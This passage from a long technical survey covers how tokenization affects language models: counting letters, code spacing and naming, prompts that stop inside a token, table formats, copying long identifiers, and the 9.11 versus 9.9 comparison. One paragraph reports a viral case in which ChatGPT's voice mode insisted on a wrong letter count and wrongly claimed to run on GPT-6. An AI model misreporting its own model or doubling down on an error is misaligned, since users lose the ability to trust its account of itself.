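| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The tokenizer stayed the same, so the split can't have made accurate counting impossible. Conde and colleagues think the model learned how many r's each token contains, which is the method that Boman's proof allows. (Their own example is wrong, though. They split "strawberry" into `str` `raw` `berry`, which has one r too many.)

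Training on *r* nearly eliminated the errors with *m* but had almost no effect on those with *a*. Conde and colleagues take the improvement with *m* as a sign that the model partly learned to count in general. They don't explain why *a* is an exception.

Such training can damage other skills. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The model also became somewhat worse at following instructions. The training answers included written reasoning, so the model may have learned to spell words out first instead of learning the letter counts for each token.

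### Putting the letters into the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues tried to supply the missing information directly. In their *spelling bee embeddings*, each token's input combines its ordinary embedding with a second one built from its spelling:

*e* = ½ (*e*<sub>token</sub> + *e*<sub>letters</sub>)

They compute *e*<sub>letters</sub> by adding up one learned embedding for each of the token's first 16 bytes (in English, a byte is one letter) and rescaling the total. They also rotate each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. For `berry`, the sum includes the embedding for r twice, so the number of r's is part of the input.

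They trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the added letters, on the same data in the same order. The largest had about 800 million parameters. After three solved examples, they scored as follows:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With letters |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Spell a word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

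This comparison is some of the best evidence that hidden letters contribute to counting errors. Only the information about spelling changed, while the text and its split into tokens stayed the same. The comparison also avoids the problems with separators, and the models had learned to use the letters from the start.

It also shows that access to the letters isn't enough. The improved model still got almost three quarters of the counting questions wrong, and on the reversal task both models wrote the word forwards. However, models of this size are weak at most tasks, and the added letters might make more or less difference in a large model.

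Rabe and colleagues also report that the models with letters predicted ordinary text slightly better, as if they had trained with about 8% more computation. Most of this benefit probably has little to do with spelling, because the loss fell from 2.912 to 2.897 with the correct letters and still fell to 2.901 when each token received the letters of a random other token.

Itzhak and Levy found no lasting benefit from adding spelling information to a model's embeddings before its main training. After 1,000 training steps, the models with and without this information predicted text almost equally well. They measured only text prediction, so their result doesn't rule out an improvement in counting. Byte-level models go further and process the letters themselves, but this makes their sequences much longer.

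### After the strawberry question

The original "strawberry" question is no longer a useful test because the leading models were answering it correctly by November 2025. Rabe and colleagues found that small changes to the question still led to mistakes. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on some variants, and Gemini miscounted when the researchers misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. The researchers also published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself.

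If so, a correct answer may be a memorized fact about one word. The failures show that the skill didn't fully carry over to similar questions. Rabe and colleagues picked the examples from a handful of attempts, so the examples don't show how often models fail.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2025 models with people more systematically. Both had to count the letters in English words, the components in Chinese characters and the basic letters that make up Korean syllables. Averaged over the three languages, people got 98.2% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.7%, OpenAI's o3 75.5%, Claude Opus 4 56.4% and GPT-4o 40.5%. These averages don't show how well the models counted English letters alone.

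In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen" spread widely. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the system spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still insisted that it had three e's instead of four. The system claimed to be running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode uses an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so.

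The mistake is therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Hidden letters are also an unlikely cause, since the system had just named every letter. A single video can't establish the cause, but the error looks more like those in the list experiment, where models could see every item and still gave the wrong number.

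## Code: spacing, names and prompts that stop inside a token

Program code allows a test of tokenization that ordinary words don't, because an extra space or a different naming style can change the tokens completely, often without changing what the program does. A compiler, the software that translates a program for the computer, always reads `x+1` as a name, an operator and a number. A language model's tokenizer splits code according to the statistics of text instead of the programming language's grammar, so it may merge a bracket with a colon or cut a name in the middle.

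*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested nine open models with such harmless changes and found that the changes often turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

The test had 1,546 tasks with Java or Python programs. The models had to fix a bug, translate a program into the other language, or describe in words what it does. To score a description, Li and colleagues gave it back to the model and checked whether the model could write a working program from it.

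They applied 24 rewrite rules, one at a time. Six change the naming style and 18 add spaces. Here are three examples:

| Change | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Space after a dot | `.factor` `ial` | `.` `␣factorial` |
| Space before a colon | `␣main` `():` | `␣main` `()` `␣:` |
| Underscore instead of a capital | `␣sorted` `L` `st` | `␣sorted` `_lst` |

(In the second example, the token with the colon also includes the line break after it.) When translating the program with the original tokens, the model named the factorial function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`. The first change, adding a space, corrected the translation.

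Li and colleagues measured *sensitivity*, the share of rewritten programs for which the result flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It averaged 9.26% for naming changes and 8.29% for spacing changes. The next table gives the rates by model size:

| Models (small, medium, large) | Naming: small | Medium | Large | Spacing: small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 11.5% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
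| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B, 6.7B, 33B) | 9.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

The largest models handled unusual spacing better, but the medium ones did no better than the small ones. The differences between model sizes were not statistically significant for naming.

Most flips canceled out, and averaged over the nine models, a rewrite changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +0.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for Llama 3 8B on Java programs with a space after every operator, from 43.2% to 34.9%. But usually rewrites seem to have changed the results on borderline problems in both directions, without making the code much harder to understand.

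### Tokens or unfamiliar style

Every rewrite changes the text as well as the tokens, so the flips could also come from the unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues counted some of the spacing patterns on GitHub, and every rewritten form they counted was rarer than the original. In Java code, for example, `()` appeared 144 million times and `( )` appeared 195,000 times.

Rarity doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well, though. The rarest form in Java was a space between a closing bracket and a dot, and it lowered average accuracy by only 0.16 points. A space between a dot and a name was far more common, yet it lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. The tokens may matter more than the style. But the search may also have counted sentences in code comments, where a space normally follows a full stop. The rules also make different numbers of changes per program, and the two that added the most spaces had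 some of the largest effects.

Li and colleagues compared programs in which a rewrite changed how at least one name was split into tokens with programs in which every name kept the same tokens. In the large models, results flipped more often in the first group. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, naming changes flipped 10.8% of results in the first group and 6.6% in the second. This is only a correlation, because longer programs have more names that could split differently and probably more changes overall.

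The new splits also can't explain most of the flips. If both groups had flipped at the lower rate, the overall rates for the three large models would have been 7% to 26% lower. Tokenization could still cause the remaining flips, since `factorial` and `␣factorial` are different vocabulary entries even though they contain the same letters.

The study's internal analysis doesn't settle the question either. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's hidden states before and after each rewrite, at the last token of the changed passage. The similarity was close to zero at the first layer, rose in the middle layers, and fell again at the end. They conclude that the problem starts in the early layers, but different tokens have different embeddings, so similarity would be low at the first layer even if the model later recovered completely.

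In the middle layers, the hidden states of the two versions became similar for most rules, much as those of split words come to resemble those of the whole word. They stayed far apart for two rules: a space inside empty brackets and a space between a closing bracket and a dot. These were also the two rarest forms in the Java counts, which is consistent with the model being affected by unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues didn't copy hidden states from one version into the other to see whether the answer changed, so they can't tell whether these differences cause the flips.

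Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the tokens. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose which of four descriptions matched a program. Making every character a separate token raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9%. The normal tokens therefore weren't the best for this task, although the longer input also gave the model more computation. The same split lowered the model's scores on 20 other benchmarks by about a fifth on average.

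Removing optional formatting from code hardly affected models' average performance in *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Ten models filled in missing code in four programming languages, with and without the indentation, spaces and line breaks that the languages don't require. Removing this formatting cut the input tokens by about a quarter. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.1% of the problems with the formatting and 80.0% without it.

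When Pan and colleagues removed only one kind of formatting at a time, Gemini 1.5 did significantly worse, while Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 stayed within 1.6 points of their normal scores. Removing one kind changes fewer tokens than removing all three, so Gemini's drop was probably caused by the unusual, partly formatted code. The averages don't rule out changes between right and wrong answers on individual problems, but they suggest that changed tokens in the input rarely make a capable model worse at code overall.

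### Prompts that stop inside a token

Tokenization causes a much clearer failure when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. Researchers call this the *partial token problem*. The end of the prompt forces a token boundary where the tokenizer would not normally put one, so the model has to continue a sequence it hardly ever saw in training.

A prompt that stops inside a token can make the intended word less likely. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Hello wor", which OLMo 2 1B receives as `Hello` `␣wor`. The obvious next token is `ld`, but the tokenizer always encodes "world" after a space as `␣world`, so `ld` never followed `␣wor` in training. The model gives `ld` a probability of only 0.0005. If the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives `␣world` a probability of 0.03, which is 60 times higher.

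A space at the end of a prompt can have the same effect. "I like" normally becomes `I` `␣like`, with the space attached to the second word. If the prompt is "I" followed by a space, the tokens are `I` `␣`, and the next token would have to be `like` instead of `␣like`.

In code, prompts that stop inside a token cause trouble mainly when they end in punctuation. If a programmer asks a model to continue `def main()`, Python requires a colon next. But the tokenizer usually encodes the brackets and colon together as `():`, so the separate token `()` suggests that no colon follows. The prompt looks complete to the programmer, unlike one that stops partway through a word, such as "wor".

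Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how often the end of a punctuation mark falls inside a token in code from six programming languages. For six of the seven tokenizers tested, the rate was between 50% and 68%. Gemma's tokenizer merges less punctuation, and its rates were 16% to 33%. The problem also affects languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, where 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token.

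They then tested the effect with a trivial task. They gave the model a short Python program, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition, which stopped inside a token. For comparison, they cut the same beginning back to the previous token boundary.

| Model | Punctuation boundaries inside a token (Python) | Correct from a token boundary | Correct from inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|
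| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 88.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68% | 99.3% | 6.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 66% | 99.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25% | 99.6% | 4.0% |

The correct text was already in the prompt, so the task itself can't have been too hard. The right token typically became about 900 times less likely in Llama, but only about ten times less likely in Gemma. Gemma's tokenizer makes the problem rarer, but when it did occur, even this smaller drop left another token more likely than the right one in almost every case.

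Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text, and so assign a lower probability to `ld` after `␣wor`.

The test includes only prompts that stop inside a token and accepts only the exact continuation, so these scores don't mean that models fail on 95% of real code completions. Some of the mistakes were only an extra space, for example before `append`, which Python would often accept. But Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they asked the models to complete code from a description instead of copying it.

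### StarCoder's lost points

Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, tested how this problem affects programs by running the code that StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, wrote for short programming tasks. StarCoder's tokenizer often merges a line break with the spaces that follow it, so a prompt that ends with a line break stops inside a token.

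StarCoder solved 44.0% of ordinary JavaScript problems with a correction for partial tokens and 27.2% without it. The correction made a larger difference in Python (42.5% versus 7.5%) and TypeScript (42.3% versus 7.0%), but none in Go. A single invisible character at the end of a prompt can therefore make a model look far less capable than it is in benchmark comparisons.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues also cut unfinished Python programs at different points. The last column shows StarCoder's score without the correction when they shortened the prompt to avoid the partial token.

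| Where the prompt stops | No correction | With correction | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30.3% | 56.6% | 53.4% |
| Inside a group of punctuation marks | 45.1% | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| After the spaces that indent a line | 17.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| After a single space between words | 54.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Ending a prompt with a space between words did little harm here, but ending it with the last space of an indentation did a lot. The tokenizer normally encodes four spaces and `return` as two tokens: three spaces, then `␣return`. If the prompt ends after all four spaces, they form one token, and the next word has to start without a space. The correction didn't fully make up for this.

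### Backing up and matching the typed characters

The correction, which Athiwaratkun and colleagues call *token alignment*, works while the model is generating text and needs no retraining. In one of their examples, a programmer has started a function that finds the three largest numbers in a list, and the last letters typed are `re`. Without the correction, the model continues with `re = []` and starts a clumsy loop. With the correction, it writes `return sorted(l, reverse=True)[:3]`. The steps are:

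1. Remove the last few tokens from the prompt (three by default), but keep their text. For simplicity, suppose that the only token removed is `re`.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Rule out all tokens that conflict with the typed letters. `return` and `result` remain because they start with "re", and `r` remains because the "e" could follow in the next token. `for` and `if` drop out.
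4. Pick one of the remaining tokens. If it is `return`, the typed letters are all matched. If it is `r`, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the letter "e".
5. Once nothing is left to match, generate text as usual.

The matching adds only a few milliseconds, although the model must also regenerate the removed text. Scores stayed about the same on prompts that didn't stop inside a token, so a program can use the method without first checking where the prompt ends.

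A similar method called *token healing* backs up by only one token, which isn't always enough. Llama 3.2 splits "processin" into `␣process` `in`. If the method removes only `in`, the model must continue from `␣process`, which `ing` rarely follows because `␣processing` is a single token. Removing both tokens solves this. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that backing up by one token gave scores about 3.7% lower on average than backing up by three.

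Both methods can still distort the model's choices, because they pick one token at a time and don't check how likely the rest of the match is. Hayase and colleagues developed an exact method, ByteSampler, which calculates the probability of the next character *c* from the text itself:

P(*c* follows the typed text) = P(text starts with the typed text + *c*) / P(text starts with the typed text)

For "Hello wor", ByteSampler lists every token sequence that starts with these letters and that the tokenizer could produce. The list includes `Hello` `␣world` but not `Hello` `␣wor` `ld`. For each possible next character, ByteSampler then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with it. The list stays short because only the last few letters can belong to different tokens. In an efficiency test, the method processed an average of 24.2 tokens, compared with the usual 23.5.

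Xu and colleagues compared token healing and ByteSampler on copying tasks with Qwen3-32B. Token healing raised accuracy on code from 5.1% to 94.1%, and ByteSampler raised it to 100%. In German, where compound words cause partial tokens, token healing reached only 83.2%, while ByteSampler again reached 100%. Because the tasks only required copying, a perfect score means that ByteSampler removed the partial token problem, but the model would still make other errors on harder tasks.

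Developers can also train a model to handle partial tokens. DeepSeek randomly split some of the merged punctuation tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training data for this reason, but didn't publish a comparison without the splitting. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that training on randomly split words worked almost as well as their correction in many cases, and that combining the two worked slightly better.

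Prompts that stop inside a token are mainly a problem for software that continues a person's text directly. Most chatbot users never encounter it, because special markers separate their message from the answer. In *Character Prefix Conditioning*, Jackson, of the code editor company Cursor, describes it as a practical obstacle to code completion, because a programmer may pause anywhere, including in the middle of a token.

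A prompt can also stop inside a token when a developer writes the beginning of a chatbot's answer. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a request to Claude fails if this text ends with a space. The excerpted documentation includes no tokenization test, but the rule avoids a common kind of partial token. Newer models may not accept such text at all. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reports such an error for Claude Opus 4.7 on the cloud platform Databricks.

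### Tokenizers fitted to syntax

Li and colleagues call for tokenizers that follow the grammar of code. To measure how well a tokenizer does this, Meister uses a syntax tree, which breaks a program into its smallest grammatical units, such as names, operators and brackets. The *alignment* score is the share of these units that both start and end at a token boundary. In `main():`, for example, the token `():` combines two brackets and a colon, so none of these three units counts as aligned.

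Changing the rules that cut text before byte pair encoding can improve alignment. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) split names at capitals and underscores, so `XMLHttpRequest` becomes `XML` `Http` `Request`. If the parts often occur together, their method can later merge them into a single token. Common names therefore take few tokens, and no token can combine one part of a name with only a fragment of the next. A rare part may still be split into several tokens. On general text, each token held about 20% more text than with standard tokenizers. Schmidt and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained with their tokenizer writes better code.

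*LangMAP* keeps a model's vocabulary and changes only how the tokenizer chooses among its entries. Byte pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, which can block a sensible split. In the German word "Rathaus" (town hall), an early merge of "t" and "h" prevents the split into `Rat` and `haus`, even if both are in the vocabulary. Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *LangMAP*, instead estimate how common each token is in each human or programming language. They score a possible split by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

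score = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2) × … × *p*(token *n*)

The tokenizer calculates the best split for each language and uses the one with the highest score, so it works without a language label.

Meister and colleagues tried this with eight tokenizers and nine programming languages. Alignment improved in all 72 combinations, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The share of names split into several tokens fell by 0.9 points.

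They didn't train a model on code with the new splits, so we don't know whether the better alignment leads to better programs. Their tests on human languages give little reason to expect much improvement. They trained two small models further on Hungarian, Turkish and other languages, and compared the new splits with the original ones on a grammar test. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant improvement, for Hungarian in Qwen2.5 0.5B, and Llama 3.2 1B didn't show it. When trained on one language at a time, the models also became slightly worse at predicting text with the new splits. A model trained from scratch with the new splits might do better, since it wouldn't have to unlearn the old ones.

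Better alignment could still help with code completion in a way that these tests wouldn't detect. If brackets and colons are separate tokens, a prompt that ends after a bracket no longer stops inside a token. Gemma's tokenizer already comes closer to this than the others that Xu and colleagues examined. However, separate tokens make sequences longer, because code contains so much punctuation. A prompt that ends in the middle of a name would also still need one of the corrections.

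## Tables, identifiers and decimals

The exact position of each character matters in tables and text-based maps, as it does in code, but tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters. Long identifiers such as account numbers are also difficult because a model can't work out a missing digit from the others. There is much less evidence that tokenization causes errors with such data than with arithmetic, because hardly any studies have changed the tokens while keeping the data the same.

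### Ten practical tasks

In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave nine models 1,700 problems from ten tasks in four domains: sequence conversion, text cleanup, structured data and two-dimensional patterns. To separate tokenization errors from reasoning errors, they chose tasks that need little logic and put the rules in the prompt. In the DNA task, for example, the model only has to replace each letter with its partner.

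The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. (The first two rows are parts of the same task, and the last row is a score that gives credit for partly correct answers.)

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a word appearing letter by letter | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Apply the backspaces in a typing log | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Encode and decode simple ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
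| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 |
| Restore text with swapped characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 |
| Mask digits in private numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 |
| Read a tree diagram | 78 | 95 | 43 | 96 |
| Read a game map (Sokoban) | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 |
| Find five stones in a diagonal row | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 |
| Compare two pictures made of characters | 7 | 97 | 4 | 98 |

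DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reason in writing before they answer. R1 beat V3 on every task except drawing tables, although both models group digits and letters into tokens the same way. Hou and colleagues found that R1 often wrote out the tokens character by character before answering. This took many more tokens. R1 used 12,665 per problem on the character pictures, compared with 1,331 for V3.

When Hou and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score on diagonal rows rose from 42% to 97%, but it used more than six times as many tokens. Its score on masking private numbers rose only from 86% to 88%, with four times as many tokens.

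More reasoning didn't always help. When Hou and colleagues fixed the number of tokens a 7B reasoning model used on biological sequences, its score peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then fell. They call this overthinking, but they inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model began to end its reasoning early, so forcing it to continue may partly explain the drop.

Drawing tables is the task closest to everyday work with structured data, and its results are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 got 95% of the cells right and GPT-5 got 66%, but GPT-5 aligned more of its tables. The 7B reasoning model aligned 57.1% of its tables, more than GPT-5, but got only 21% of the cells right. Since 57.1% is four out of seven, this alignment score may be based on only a handful of tables. Misalignment is also a minor error in Markdown, because a table with uneven columns still works.

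The design rules out missing knowledge as a cause of most errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Many of the tasks require counting or tracking positions, which is also difficult for models when every item is a separate word. Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with each letter or map symbol as its own token. Some of the small models' zero scores could also be due to formatting errors, because answers without the required tags counted as wrong.

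### Several encodings of the same text

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. A word with *n* letters has *n* − 1 places where a split could fall, so there are up to 2<sup>*n* − 1</sup> ways to divide it, or 2,048 for the 12 letters of "unbelievable". Only splits whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are possible. A model could write the word as a single token or as `un` `bel` `ievable`, and the text would look the same.

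Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that models mistake such encodings for different words. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 replacements, there were three possible outcomes:

- The model wrote a different word, as instructed.
- It repeated the original word with the same tokens.
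- It repeated the original word with different tokens.

Ayoobi and colleagues call the last outcome a *phantom edit*, and believe that the model treats the word as replaced. Their examples include `Jub` `ilee` becoming `J` `ub` `ilee`, and "HIV" becoming `H` `IV`. Phantom edits occurred in both large and small models.

Most of these cases probably have a simpler explanation. In a closer analysis of Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one token with one other token. Two vocabulary entries can't stand for exactly the same text, so the tokens in each pair must differ in something the comparison ignored, usually a leading space, as in `February` and `␣February`. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word without the bracket will normally switch to the version with a space. That model didn't follow the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily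 mistaken one encoding for another word.

The remaining cases include real changes in how a word is split. They could still have occurred by chance, because Ayoobi and colleagues had the models choose tokens with some randomness.

Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5%, and most models also repeated fewer words with their original tokens. The researchers conclude that the models had been able to find replacements all along. But blocking the tokens that spell a word makes a model more likely to write another word, whatever caused the original failure. The study didn't examine hidden states, so it can't show how the models interpreted the tokens.

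Experiments that change only the input tokens suggest that models usually recognize unusual encodings. Zheng and colleagues split English prompts at random and found that Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. This ability depends on training models to follow instructions. Base models, which lack this training, often responded to text split into single characters with misspelled nonsense, as if imitating a badly typed prompt.

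Models can be less robust to non-canonical tokenization in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its average performance, about twice as much as Qwen3 8B (11.4%) or Gemma 3 12B (9.9%). Further training on varied splits reduced the problem, and even training on English alone helped in other languages.

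Models also produce unusual splits in normal use. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a measurement for Llama 2 7B in which converting the output to text and back to tokens changed fewer than 0.3% of tokens but affected 33.6% of 200-token texts. The second figure is much higher because a single changed token is enough to affect a text. If each token independently has a 0.2% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.998<sup>200</sup>, or about 33%. Readers won't notice these changes, but some watermarks, which hide a signal in the sequence of tokens, can become unreadable if one extra token shifts all the later positions.

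### Copying long identifiers

In the masking task, models had to replace the middle digits of phone, card and ID numbers with asterisks. For an 18-digit ID, they had to keep the first six digits and the last two. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the ID 776244289659577527 into six groups of three. The first six digits are exactly two tokens, but the last two are only part of the token `527`, so the model has to divide it.

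In one example that Hou and colleagues attribute to tokenization, GPT-4 masked all five ID numbers incorrectly, leaving four or five digits at the end of each instead of two. Another rule in the same prompt required leaving four digits for credit cards, so GPT-4 may have confused the rules. But in two of the five numbers, it also changed a digit that it should have copied. One number ended in 8749, and GPT-4 wrote 9749.

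Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested exact copying on a larger scale. They gave 11 open models lists of numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing every number unchanged. They ran each model 200 times at each list length.

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied | Runs with every number correct |
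|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 41% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% |

Haque and colleagues think the models lose track of which numbers they have already copied. More than half the runs with 500 numbers had no such errors. Small error rates also compound, as they do with carries in addition. A model that copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 500 right in only about 61% of runs.

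A limit on output length probably explains part of the collapse. In its best runs, gpt-oss-120b got 269 of 300 numbers right on the shorter list and 271 of 500 on the longer one. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 265 and 259 right, respectively. If the mistakes were random, both models should have got many more numbers right on the longer list. Haque and colleagues also suspect a limit, but they didn't have the output lengths to check.

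Tokenization could matter here mainly through length. Each number takes about 11 tokens when the digits are grouped in threes and 29 when every digit is a token. With 100 numbers, the two gpt-oss models, two Llama 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which all use three-digit groups, copied more than 97% on average. Qwen3-Coder and Code Llama, which use single digits, copied 44% and 37%. These models differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that larger tokens make exact copying harder.

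A tokenizer can also split the same text differently in an original and its copy. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models became worse at extracting answers from a passage when the answer was split differently on its own than within the passage. Neither the masking task nor the copying test compared different splits of the same identifier, so the effect on account numbers or ID codes is unknown. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping such data in a separate file and having ordinary software insert and check it.

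### CSV, JSON, Markdown and HTML

The same row of a table looks quite different in common data formats:

- CSV separates the values with commas: `Asia,100,120`
- Markdown separates them with vertical bars: `| Asia | 100 | 120 |`
- JSON usually repeats the column names: `{"Region": "Asia", "Q1": 100, "Q2": 120}`

HTML surrounds each table cell with tags. Changing a table's format therefore changes the tokens, but it also changes the length of the text, how familiar it is to the model, and how clearly it shows the table's structure.

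The differences in accuracy between table formats are usually small. *TeleTables* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 32B answered 85.6% of questions about telecommunications tables correctly in HTML and 83.6% in JSON or Markdown. Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), Markdown saved 8–17% of the tokens in long documents with tables, and accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher than with HTML.

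Longer formats can still be useful. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), models were slightly more accurate overall with JSON than with Markdown. JSON helped them look up values, probably because the column name is next to each value. But it made them worse at calculations that depend on the order of several rows, which the study attributes to the extra formatting.

Models may also do better with some formats because they are more familiar with them. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) attributes HTML's advantage in GPT models to the web pages in their training data. A test by Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, suggests that a model doesn't need to be familiar with the exact format. They extended Markdown with a few symbols for merged cells and multi-level headings, which CSV and ordinary Markdown can't represent. Five models did about as well with this new format as with HTML, and it used fewer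 tokens. However, the format resembles Markdown, which is very familiar to the models.

Kim and colleagues used 1,089 artificial tables so they could control the structure. They kept only questions for which two small models gave the expected answer. This removed many faulty questions but probably also many difficult ones, which might have shown larger differences between formats.

Length and visible structure explain these results better than token boundaries do. None of the studies tested a model on the same CSV or Markdown text split into different tokens, as Zheng and colleagues did with numbers, so they can't show how much the boundaries matter.

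### Why models judged 9.11 larger than 9.9

In July 2024, several chatbots became known for saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. According to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao made this error, while chatbots from Baidu and Tencent answered correctly.

The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization. Many tokenizers split these numbers into `9` `.` `11` and `9` `.` `9`, and the survey argues that the model compares the last tokens, where 11 is larger than 9.

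But models with single-digit tokens can make the same mistake. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 and writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Its tokenizer has no token for 11, so the model must have combined the two digits itself. The error is in comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and different tokens wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

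Another explanation is that models don't read the figures as decimals. Software version 9.11 comes after 9.9, verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users said they meant the numerical value. This fits the explanation, but the clearer question might also have made the models calculate more carefully.

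*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B when it wrongly answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The model makes this error when the prompt uses a chat or question-and-answer format, but answers correctly in a simpler format. The numbers have the same tokens in each format, so the way they are split can't be the whole cause.

The model also correctly judged 8.7 to be larger than 8.12, even in the question-and-answer format. Both explanations would have predicted another error, because the token `12` is larger than `7` and version 8.12 comes after 8.7. Perhaps 9.11 is a special case because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sandoval didn't test this.

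To find the cause, Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the simple prompt into the question-and-answer prompt, and the model then gave the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error. In the failing prompts, features of the hidden states that respond to the question-and-answer format were also about 1.5 times as active. This is good evidence that the format affects the comparison through layer 10, but it doesn't show whether the model processed the numbers as dates or as version numbers.

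The experiment is narrower than 1,000 runs per prompt might suggest. Sandoval turned randomness off, so the runs amount to repeating one test. Only two of the five pairs of decimals produced the error, and the repair worked for only one of those two. Sandoval also found that any eight even-numbered heads could repair the error, but no odd-numbered heads could. The numbering of heads is essentially arbitrary, so this pattern needs confirmation in other models.

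*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* found that Gemma 2 2B's hidden states contained the correct comparison, but the last layer pushed the model towards answering "yes". Switching off about 50 neurons removed many of the errors. The model still seemed to be influenced by how many decimal places a number had, which is easy to detect when each digit is its own token.

Most newer models get the original question right. In *Which number is larger?*, an undated poll of models by the company Opper, 41 of 48 answers were 9.9. Models can still make mistakes when the two numbers are written in different ways. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports such errors with pairs like 5.7 × 10² and 580.

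## Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

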